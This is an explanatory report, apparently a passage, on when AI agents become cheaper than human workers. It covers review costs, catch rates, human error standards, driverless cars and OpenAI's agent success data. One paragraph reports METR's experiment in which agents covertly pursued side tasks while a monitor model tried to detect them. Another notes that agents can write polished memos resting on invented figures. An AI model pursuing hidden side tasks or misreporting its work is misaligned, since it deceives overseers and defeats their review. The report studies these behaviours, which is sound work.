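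### Paying for a higher success rate

So far we have treated the agent's success rate as fixed, but an employer can often buy a higher one. Economists studied this before agents existed, for computer vision systems that companies train to recognize objects or defects in images.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, asked people familiar with each of about 400 visual tasks how accurate a worker must be to do it acceptably. They then estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and compared that cost with the wages the system would save. In one example, a bakery's five bakers spend 6 percent of their time looking for spoiled ingredients. Automating this work could save the bakery at most $14,000 a year, far less than a custom system costs.

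They found that only 23 percent of the wages paid for visual tasks would be worth automating if each company built its own systems. If one system served the whole economy, the figure would be 88 percent, because the cost of building it would be spread over far more work. Required accuracy was one of the assumptions that mattered most, but changing any single cost assumption never raised the 23 percent figure above 33 percent. The estimates are weakest for the roughly 40 percent of tasks that needed more than 95 percent accuracy, because the underlying cost data stopped at 95 percent.

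Svanberg and colleagues considered only systems that match a human worker, reasoning that a less accurate one couldn't replace anybody. Several of them dropped that restriction in a later paper, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026). In its model, a company chooses the accuracy that minimizes its total cost, and people do whatever the system leaves undone. For example, a system might narrow an X-ray down to a few likely findings and leave the final decision to a radiologist.

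Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a company should stop when the next gain costs more than the labor it saves. This often happens well before full automation. Li and colleagues estimate that it pays individual companies to automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the wages for visual tasks, mostly through partial automation. The 2024 paper's estimate was 23 percent, but it used a different cost model, so the drop doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive.

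Both papers take the required accuracy from surveys, and neither puts a price on a missed error, which the break-even formula can do. Raising an agent's success rate by one percentage point saves 1 percent of the average cost of a failure on each task. In the $200 example, that is $3.80 with a $2,000 loss and $21.80 with a $20,000 loss. With the larger loss, it is worth paying $20 more per run for a model that succeeds only one point more often.

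Today's agents usually need no special training for each task, so their fixed costs are lower than those of a custom vision system. But connecting an agent to a company's software and writing tests still costs money. A $10,000 setup spread over 100 tasks adds $100 to each, which raises the break-even success rate with a $2,000 loss from 55 percent to 82 percent. Spread over 10,000 tasks, the same setup adds $1 to each and barely changes the break-even rate.

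### Why no single threshold exists

The break-even rate depends mostly on the cost of checking a task and the loss from a missed error, each relative to the cost of doing the task. The table gives break-even rates for an agent that costs 2.5 percent as much as a person, assuming that review catches 90 percent of failures.

| Cost of review, relative to doing the task | Missed error costs as much as the task | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
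|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 51% | 92% |
| 12.5% | 15% | 55% | 92% |
| 50% | 53% | 75% | 96% |
| 75% | 78% | 88% | 98% |
| No review | 3% | 90% | 99% |

When errors are cheap, the cost of checking determines the break-even success rate, and it is often best not to check at all. When errors are very expensive, the break-even rate is above 90 percent however cheap review is, unless review catches nearly all errors. METR's 50 and 80 percent thresholds are each reasonable for some tasks in the table and far off for others.

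The break-even rate can also change with the length of the task, which makes it harder to use with a task horizon. Suppose an agent has a 4-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 1, and review costs 12.5% as much as the task. If a missed error always costs ten times as much as the task, the break-even rate is 55% at every length, and using the agent saves money on tasks of up to 3 hours 14 minutes. If a missed error costs 100 times as much as the task, the limit is about 20 minutes.

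But the loss from an error may not depend on how long the task takes. Suppose a person costs $50 an hour and a missed error costs $2,000 on a task of any length. A shorter task then saves less labor but risks the same loss, so its break-even success rate is higher. The rate is 55 percent for a four-hour task and 83 percent for a one-hour task. The agent succeeds on 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 80 percent of one-hour tasks, just short of break-even on both. It also falls short at every other length, so giving it shorter tasks doesn't help.

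An agent with a 5-hour 50% horizon and the same slope would be cheaper than a person on every task of up to five hours. A small improvement in the horizon can therefore suddenly make a whole range of tasks worth delegating. But this depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.8, the same agent would succeed on only 78 percent of one-hour tasks, and a person would still be cheaper for those.

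## How much does human review cost, and how many errors does it miss?

The $200 example assumed that reviewing an agent's work costs an eighth as much as doing the task, and that reviewers catch 90 percent of failures. That cost is about right for short software tasks but too low for longer office work. In OpenAI's GDPval calculation, reviewing took 27 percent as long as doing the task. The 90 percent catch rate is probably too high for hard tasks. Two experiments suggest a rate of 60 percent or less, though the evidence is indirect.

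### Time spent checking

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which METR recorded how developers spent their time. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and models from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools.

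The researchers labeled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4 percent waiting for it. Because tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, reviewing and cleaning up took roughly 11 percent of the time the work would have taken without AI.

That figure is probably too low for a task that an agent does from start to finish, because these developers still wrote much of the code themselves. They also accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, so they reviewed more than two for each one they kept. On the other hand, they knew their projects so well that they could do the work themselves unusually quickly, which makes any time spent checking look large by comparison.

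METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, and new ones took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR calls the result unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks for this reason, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably drove others away.

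The missing tasks were mostly ones where developers expected AI to help a lot, so METR thinks the true speedup is larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for this, using values chosen to favor AI, and gets a speedup of 20 percent.

Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long each task had taken. If a person has other work to do while waiting, the break-even formula counts only the time they spend on instructions, checking and repairs. METR's totals don't separate these, so we can't tell from them whether checking takes more or less of a developer's time than it did in early 2025.

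### A company where agents write most of the code

Review time per task matters more as the number of tasks grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing about twice as many pull requests as before the announcement, and the company labeled about 90 percent of them as written by AI.

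The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers also left written comments less often, on about 21 percent of all pull requests, down from about 39 percent.

By these figures, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The number of pull requests without a human comment roughly quadrupled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the additional pull requests mostly got a quick approval or no human review.

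The thinner review had no visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may never have caught much. But an error that nobody has noticed yet doesn't lead to a reversal, and He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain.

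After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. This elapsed time includes waiting, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend 20 percent more hours on them.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, or 15 to 25 percent of a 40-hour week. Among those who could compare reviewing before and after AI-assisted coding began, 56 percent said keeping up had become harder and 22 percent said it had become easier. Only about 9 percent of the people invited responded, and those struggling with reviews may have been more likely to do so.

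### How many errors get through

To measure a catch rate, a researcher has to know which results were wrong, either by planting errors or by having someone check the work again after the reviewer has finished. Newman and colleagues relied on developers' own accounts, and He and colleagues could see only errors that somebody later fixed, so neither study gives a catch rate.

Lijo's example of consultants using GPT-4 on a task too hard for it gives a rough estimate of the share of errors that human review catches. The consultants got 60 percent of answers right. If GPT-4's own answer was always wrong, they corrected 60 percent of its errors. If it was sometimes right and they usually kept its right answers, they corrected a smaller share. Consultants working alone did much better, so some of those using GPT-4 must have accepted errors they wouldn't have made themselves.

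The chest X-ray example from Huang and colleagues looks worse. With the AI's help, the clinician got only one more case right than the AI did alone. If the clinician never overruled a correct reading, they corrected just one of the AI's 24 wrong readings. But a single mistake made a whole reading count as wrong, so the clinician may have caught some errors without getting the whole reading right. Working alone, the clinician was wrong in more than half the cases, and people can't reliably correct work they couldn't do themselves.

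Neither experiment tested ordinary review, and reviewers may catch far more errors in routine work they know well. Still, the break-even rate is so sensitive to the catch rate that an employer shouldn't assume reviewers catch 90 percent of errors without evidence. The table uses the $200 task, with $5 for the agent and $25 for review.

| Share of failures caught | Break-even rate, $2,000 loss | Break-even rate, $20,000 loss |
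|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 98% |
| 60% | 82% | 98% |
| 70% | 77% | 97% |
| 90% | 55% | 92% |
| 99% | 22% | 57% |

In Lijo's model, reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve, because they spend less time looking when errors are rarer. The share of results with a missed error stays at about 0.85 percent, so reviewers miss about 9 percent of errors when the agent fails 10 percent of the time, but 85 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time. If a reviewer used to a 1 percent error rate doesn't look longer at a new kind of work on which the agent fails 10 percent of the time, about 8.5 percent of results will contain a missed error, ten times as many as before.

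Huang and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, even when the AI was less accurate on them, and checked it less carefully under time pressure. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 47 percent of developers said they now more often review less thoroughly than they want to, while 19 percent said they do so less often. Forty percent said they see subtly incorrect code more often, and 26 percent said less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but would have broken how almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the change was in the shared code.

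### When reviewers are the scarce resource

Running more agents at once doesn't give a company more reviewers. In Wang and Rachev's model, the review queue stays under control only if the average number of cases too risky to leave to the AI is below the number the experts can handle.

Suppose agents finish 100 tasks a day, and the company's safety rule sends 40 of them to reviewers on a normal day and 90 on a day when the AI performs badly. The reviewers can check 60 a day. If one day in five is bad, an average of 50 tasks a day need review, and the queue stays manageable even though it grows by 30 on each bad day. If every other day is bad, the average is 65, and the queue keeps growing.

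If the work grew 3.1-fold and the review team 1.5-fold, as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers would have to check 155 tasks a day but could check only 90, even with one bad day in five. A company in that position would need to hire more reviewers, accept fewer tasks or loosen its rule. The company in the study reviewed a smaller share of its changes, and its queue for careful review still never returned to its earlier speed.

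A shortage of reviewers raises the break-even rate. If an hour of review keeps the reviewer from other work worth three times their pay, the $25 review effectively costs $75, and the break-even rate for the $2,000 loss rises from 55 to 68 percent. Halving the review time would make the review cheaper but raise the break-even rate further, to 76 percent, if the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time, as in Lijo's model. Under that model, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors in the full time catches only 68 percent in half of it.

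A company with too few reviewers should also choose tasks by how much they save per minute of review. A task that saves $60 and needs ten minutes of checking is a better use of a reviewer's time than one that saves $100 and needs thirty.

### Tests and AI reviewers

Automated tests are the most useful substitute for human review when a program can recognize a correct result. Suppose free tests catch 80 percent of the agent's failures in the $200 example, and a reviewer checks only the work that passes. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of the remaining failures, the break-even success rate for the $2,000 loss falls from 55 to 21 percent.

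But the failures that pass the tests are likely to be the hardest for a reviewer to spot. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the break-even rate is 53 percent, hardly better than without tests. In that case, the tests mostly catch errors the reviewer would have caught anyway. This is especially likely when the agent writes its own tests, because an agent that misunderstands the request can write tests for the wrong thing and pass them all. Software maintainers also reject some work that passes every test.

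A second model can check work that has no clear test, but it also rejects some correct results. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks, and a free AI reviewer flags 80 percent of the failures and 20 percent of the correct results. A person who checks only the flagged work reviews 26 results instead of 100. If that person catches 90 percent of the failures they review, 2.8 errors get through, compared with one if they had checked everything.

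With the costs in the $200 example, this arrangement is the cheapest if a missed error costs between about $290 and $1,230. Below that range, it is cheaper not to check, and above it, it is cheaper to have a person check everything. If the AI reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the agent and flags only half of the failures, the range narrows to about $330 to $630. Adding an AI reviewer to a full human review is safer, since it can only increase the number of errors caught, but it saves the person time only if they check less carefully.

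METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents pursued a side task while doing one of METR's usual tasks, and a second model tried to detect it. The second model's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. If a stronger checker does better, a company that already uses the best available model for the work will have trouble finding a good checker. The experiment also tested detection of side tasks, which is different from finding honest mistakes.

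Newman and colleagues found that AI review was popular but didn't solve the workload problem. Of the developers who answered, 78 percent thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 percent said it had made them faster. Yet those who used it were no more likely to say they could keep up. If anything, they reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Reviewers also have to check the AI's comments. Of those who had received such comments, 89 percent said they checked whether the comments were valid, and 56 percent had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones.

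### Sampling and agents that flag their own doubts

Checking a random sample of results saves review time but lets through errors in the unchecked results. If tasks are all alike, each review saves the same amount on average, so it is cheapest to check either everything or nothing. Sampling is useful mainly for measuring the agent's error rate and noticing when it changes. Reviewers' misses make that measurement less precise. If they catch only 60 percent of errors, finding none in 300 results shows that the error rate is below about 1.7 percent, rather than the 1 percent it would show if they caught every error.

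An employer can estimate the catch rate by having two people check the same sample independently. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching, marking and recapturing animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 18, and 12 are the same. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 20, which suggests a catch rate of about 60 percent. If 18 errors are about 60 percent of the total, the sample probably contains about 30, and the two reviewers together found 26. The true catch rate is lower than this estimate if some errors are hard for everyone to see, because both reviewers will miss them.

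Checking is more efficient if reviewers know where to look. Reviewers used to decide how closely to read a change partly by who wrote it. One developer told Newman and colleagues that every change now needs the scrutiny given to an intern's work, because the reviewer can't tell how much of it the author understands. An agent that flags the uncertain parts of its work could help reviewers decide what to read closely.

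Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, succeeds on 80, and flags 30 as doubtful, including 14 of its 20 failures. It succeeds on 53 percent of the flagged tasks, just below the 55 percent break-even rate for a $2,000 loss, so a person might as well do them. Its success rate on the unflagged tasks is 91 percent, up from 80 percent overall, but reviewing them is still worthwhile when a missed error costs more than about $525. Without the flags, that threshold would be about $340.

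The flags miss errors when the agent is confident in a wrong answer, as it may be after misreading a request. Rabanser and colleagues found no consistent improvement in how well agents' confidence separates successes from failures. In Wang and Rachev's model, the chance of error at a given risk score rises when the AI's performance drifts, for example because it starts to receive a different kind of case. An employer who keeps the same cutoff will then let more errors through without any increase in the number of flags. Somebody has to keep checking some of the unflagged work to notice the change.

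## How reliable are people at the same work, and what do employers require?

People rarely succeed at 99 percent of tasks that take an hour or more, and few employers require them to. Written standards of 99 percent or higher mostly cover small steps, such as giving one dose of medicine or filling in one database field, and often apply to work that a second person has checked. Requiring an AI agent to succeed at 99 percent of hour-long tasks without review would hold it to a stricter standard than the people it replaces, though some employers have good reasons to do so.

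### How often METR's testers succeeded

The professionals whom METR paid to do its longer tasks succeeded on 51 percent of their 558 attempts. In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues instead count about 460 attempts, which would raise the success rate to 62 percent. On tasks that take under 30 seconds, METR's own staff succeeded 236 times out of 249, or 95 percent. That rate is inflated because METR had dropped the short tasks that more than one person failed and let people retry some of the questions.

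METR's pay scheme for human testers explains part of their failure rate on longer tasks. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, testers earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus of half the hourly rate for success and a further bonus of the full rate for being the fastest. Both bonuses were multiplied by the average time people took on the task. Witkin objects that hourly pay rewards slowness, though the speed bonus pushes the other way. At $100 an hour, a tester who takes the average time earns $150 an hour on a task they complete and $100 on one they fail. Testers could therefore earn more by dropping a doubtful task and starting an easier one, which an employee usually can't do. METR says the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early.

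The testers also knew little about the projects they worked on. After watching 50 recordings, METR's researchers estimated that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to forward a network port. On one change to METR's own code, the maintainer took 20 minutes and got full marks, while an outside contractor took 113 minutes and got a quarter of the marks. This is only one case, but it suggests that knowing a project makes people more reliable as well as faster.

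METR fitted the same kind of curve to its testers as to its agents and got a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. It had expected something near eight hours, because it paid people for up to eight hours per task, and it calls the result artificially low. The curve's slope is about 0.55, shallower than almost any leading agent's, so the conversion formula gives the testers an 80% horizon of about 8 minutes and a 99% horizon of about one second. The last figure isn't credible, for the same reasons that agents' 99% horizons are doubtful. But Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that agents have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80 percent success and even more at 95 percent, and according to METR's data, so do the people who tried them.

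### The human-relative horizon

If people fail so often, an agent could be compared with them instead of with a fixed rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as METR's testers. It is the length at which the two fitted curves cross. With h and β for the agent, as before, and g and γ for the testers, the curves cross where the odds of success are equal:

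(h/t)^β = (g/t)^γ

so that

t = (h^β / g^γ)^(1/(β − γ))

The testers' 50% horizon was 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5 on the older task suite. GPT-5 was more reliable on tasks shorter than about 4.5 hours, and the testers were more reliable on longer ones because their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer.

The post's main argument for this measure is that there is no evidence that people succeed at least half the time on METR-style tasks of every length. Extending the testers' curve to tasks that take a calendar month gives a success rate of about 3 percent. An agent that completed 10 percent of those tasks would do far better than the testers, but its 50% horizon would still be well under a month. For judging when agents match people, a required success rate that falls as the work gets harder makes more sense than a fixed one.

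The human-relative horizon also grows much faster, doubling every 1.9 months in the post's data while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Most of that difference comes from the formula. If the slopes stay fixed, doubling the 50% horizon h multiplies the human-relative horizon t by 2^(β/(β − γ)), which is nearly eight for the common agent slope β = 0.83 and the testers' slope γ = 0.55. A 50% horizon that doubles every 6.8 months therefore gives a human-relative horizon that doubles about every 2.3 months. Likewise, a twofold error in the 50% horizon becomes a nearly eightfold error in the human-relative one.

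The formula breaks down when the slopes are nearly equal, because it then divides by a number close to zero. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope on the older suite was about 0.58, the post calculates a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. At that length, both curves predict a success rate of a few in a million. The post warns against taking the number literally. The table gives the result for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, using slightly different slopes for the testers.

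| Testers' slope | Human-relative horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | about five working weeks |
| 0.50 | about two working years |
| 0.55 | over 200,000 years |
| 0.60 | no limit |

METR's data can't distinguish these slopes. Few of the longest tasks have human timings, so the long end of the testers' curve is uncertain. The curve may also be too shallow if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler says this is the one bias that can't be tested with the public data. The agent's slope is no more certain. If Opus 4.5 had the same 50% horizon but the common slope of 0.83, its human-relative horizon would be about 39 hours.

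The post assumes a stronger group of people, who succeed on 50 percent of 16-hour tasks rather than the 22 percent that the testers' curve predicts. Changing this assumption about how hard people tried reduces Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon from hundreds of thousands of years to 36 minutes.

Comparing success rates at task lengths METR has tested gives much steadier results. The fitted curves put Opus 4.5 at about 71 percent on one-hour tasks and 43 percent on eight-hour tasks, compared with 57 and 30 percent for the testers METR paid and 73 and 56 percent for a hypothetical stronger group. Opus 4.5 therefore did better than the testers at both lengths. It did about as well as the stronger group on one-hour tasks and clearly worse on eight-hour ones. Agents may also have an unfair advantage on some tasks. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families to HCAST's documentation and found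 that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks, which agents may have seen in training.

METR has since tried another crossing point, measured in money, called the expenditure horizon. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, this is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, which METR prices at about $2,500, and most of those hours went into ideas that failed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure needs no success rate because it already includes the cost of failed attempts by people and agents. But METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and the method works only where improvements can be measured on a scale.

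### What employers write down and what people achieve

Employers and regulators set accuracy standards in many units, and studies of human error use others, so the comparisons in the table are only rough.

| Work | Required | What people achieve | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital medical coding | commonly 95% of codes | 83% | wrong payment, refused claim |
| Transcription | 98% for live captions, with minor errors counted less | 94% of words in calls between strangers, 89% between friends and family | a viewer misunderstands |
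| Data entry for clinical trials | commonly 99.5% of fields | 99.7% typed once, 99.9% typed twice | a correction, or a wrong trial result |
| US food-assistance payments | over 94% of dollars | 89% | the state pays part of the benefits |
| Hospital pharmacy | about 99.8% of doses, for technicians who do the final check | 96.4% as filled, 99.3% after a pharmacist's check | a patient gets the wrong drug or dose |
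| Software releases | rarely a set rate | 95% for the best teams, 60% for the weakest | the release is undone or patched |

The coding figure is a median from *Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (Burns, Rigby and colleagues, 2012), which covers British hospitals. Accuracy on the main diagnosis rose from 74 to 96 percent after hospitals' income began to depend on the codes. Incentives can evidently have a large effect on how reliable people look, which is another reason to distrust METR's testers as a standard.

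Canada's broadcasting regulator set the captioning standard. The transcription results come from *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), in which Microsoft researchers measured the accuracy of professional transcribers to see whether software could match them. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled the data-entry studies and also found that people who picked the information out of medical records, instead of retyping it, got about 6.6 percent of fields wrong.

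The food-assistance figure for 2024 comes from the US Department of Agriculture and includes mistakes by both applicants and caseworkers. Starting in October 2027, a 2025 law will require states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more to cover 5 to 15 percent of the benefits. The software figures come from the 2024 report of DORA, a Google research program, and are based on development teams' own survey answers.

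The pharmacy figures also show how well review catches errors. In *How many hospital pharmacy medication dispensing errors go undetected?* (2006), Cina, Gandhi and colleagues checked about 140,000 doses that technicians had filled at one hospital. The technicians got 3.6 percent wrong, and the pharmacists' routine check caught 79 percent of those errors. That is well below the 90 percent catch rate assumed in the $200 example, even though the pharmacists knew the task thoroughly. Having a technician fill each dose and a pharmacist check it brought the hospital's accuracy above 99 percent.

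A standard per field or per dose also can't be compared directly with a success rate per task. Someone who types fields with 99.7 percent accuracy completes a 100-field form without a mistake only about 75 percent of the time, so that would be their success rate if they were scored the way METR scores agents, where one wrong answer can fail the whole task. An agent that completed 99 percent of such forms perfectly would make errors about 30 times less often per field.

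Customer service may have the loosest standards. In 2004, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office made 420 test calls to the Medicare help line. They got an accurate answer 61 percent of the time, a wrong answer 29 percent of the time and no answer the other 10 percent. The figures are old, but they show that a large public service could stay open with accuracy far below 99 percent.

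### Why an employer may demand more of a machine

Copies of one agent can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices a day and makes an error on 1 percent of them on average. If its clerks make mistakes independently, it will have about ten errors a day and almost never more than 20. If its agents all misread a new invoice format, it could have no errors for 99 days and 1,000 on the next. The average is the same, but 1,000 errors in a day can overwhelm the people who fix them and leave many customers angry at once. An employer worried about this will want a lower average, or a limit on how much work the agents do before someone checks a sample. But one correction can fix every copy, whereas clerks have to be retrained one by one.

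Agents' errors are also harder to predict. A junior accountant whose memo is clear and whose totals agree has usually understood the accounts, so a reviewer can read a tidy memo quickly. An agent can write an equally tidy memo based on an invented figure. Reviewers who rely on the usual signs of carelessness will catch fewer of an agent's errors, so the agent needs a higher success rate to compensate.

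Liability is another reason. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An employer is also liable for its staff's mistakes, but it can discipline or dismiss an employee, and an outside professional usually has insurance and a license to lose. An agent has no insurance or license, and software contracts usually limit what the seller must pay. The employer therefore bears more of the loss from a missed error, which raises the break-even success rate.

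Some of the extra strictness has no such justification. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lost confidence in a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and often chose a human forecaster who had done worse. A 2026 newsletter article, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, argues that a new METR record won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over work. If aversion is part of the reason for their reluctance, agents could pass the break-even rate in some jobs well before companies use them there.

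### When an employer accepts less

A low success rate is acceptable when checking is easy and mistakes can still be undone, as in medical dictation. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software and Professional Transcriptionists*, examined 217 notes dictated by doctors. The software made 7.4 errors per 100 words, too many for a medical record. Transcriptionists, who could compare every word with the recording, removed about 95 percent of the errors, leaving 0.4 per 100 words. A reviewer judging an X-ray or a legal argument has no such recording to compare it with.

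Software teams can also keep the loss from a missed error small, because they can release a change to 1 percent of users, watch for trouble and undo it within minutes. This is one reason they can tolerate releases that fail 5 percent of the time or more. METR's tasks resemble this work more than they resemble dispensing medicine. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, so an agent can usually find its error and try something else before it submits. Its success rate on these tasks therefore probably overstates how well it would do at work where the first error can't be undone.

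### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a well-documented case of a machine that worked most of the time for years before it could work without supervision. In October 2010, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with occasional human control, and The New York Times reported that they had covered 1,000 miles with no intervention. Waymo, which grew out of the project, began regular tests on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat in November 2017, in a suburb of Phoenix. It opened a paid driverless service to the general public there in October 2020, about ten years after Google's announcement.

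The success rate was already high in the middle of that period. Google reported to California's motor vehicle department that from September 2014 to November 2015, its cars drove 424,331 miles and test drivers had to take over 341 times because of a technical failure or a safety concern. That is once every 1,244 miles, so a ten-mile trip went without a takeover more than 99 percent of the time. By 2019, Waymo's rate was once every 13,219 miles. The tenfold improvement is only approximate, because the companies decide which takeovers to report and the cars' routes changed from year to year.

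A 99 percent success rate per trip was far too low because a failure could end in a crash. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. Most takeovers would not have ended in a crash, but a company that removes the driver has to know how many would. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate was no worse than human drivers'. The same calculation requires 300 straight passes to show a 99 percent success rate, and the distance is so large because deaths happen only about once in 100 million miles.

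Waymo started in a small area with wide roads and good weather, kept staff on call to answer the cars' questions, and measured the more common kinds of crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles without a driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. The cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse. Waymo's cars had to become much safer than the average human driver while serving only a few cities.

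Errors shared by many copies of the same software still caused trouble. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, because both misjudged how it would move. Waymo recalled the software on all 444 of its cars. In October 2023, a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

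Most office work should not have to wait as long. Under the break-even formula, a car that needs a safety driver saves nothing even if it handles 99 percent of trips alone, because the safety driver has to watch the whole trip and costs as much as an ordinary driver. Reviewing an agent's office work can cost a quarter as much as doing the task, or less, so an agent can save money at a much lower success rate. The self-driving precedent applies more closely to work in which a mistake does its harm before anyone could review it, such as operating machinery or moving money that can't be recovered.

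## How often do agents succeed at real work?

Agents succeed at real work less often than benchmark horizons suggest, and the gap depends on the kind of work and who judges it. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. The best agent of autumn 2025 produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of a set of freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do.

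### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI published the October figure on November 18, 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In March, its agents had completed only 23 percent of such tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. Success rates also differ a great deal between kinds of work.

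| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

The broad categories of communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and may overlap with the narrower categories. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from iXBT's Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

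OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) describes how the company estimates success. An AI agent reviewed records of past work and classified each task as a success or a failure. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Leaving them out can move the rate in either direction. If a quarter of all tasks had no clear outcome and only a quarter of those succeeded, for example, the true October rate for two-to-four-hour tasks would be 41 percent instead of 46. OpenAI also updated its method for November, so the rates in its two reports aren't directly comparable.

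The September report counted tasks that succeeded with human help as successes. Between January and July, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that were still true in October, agents with some steering would have finished at least 70 percent of tasks of that length, twice the unaided rate. The unaided rate probably understates how useful the agents are to a researcher willing to correct them as they work.

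### What staff chose to delegate

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give agents. Researchers learn what agents are good at and stop giving them hopeless tasks, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same. In the September data, use of agents grew notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at which agents now succeed most often.

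A shift toward easier tasks would have to be very large to explain the whole rise. Suppose agents succeeded on 70 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones throughout. To raise the average from 23 to 46 percent, the easy share would have to grow from 6 to 52 percent of all tasks in seven months. OpenAI also found that researchers delegated higher-level work over time, which pushed the rate down. Better agents probably account for a good part of the rise, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. Giving each new model the same set of tasks, as a benchmark does, would settle the question.

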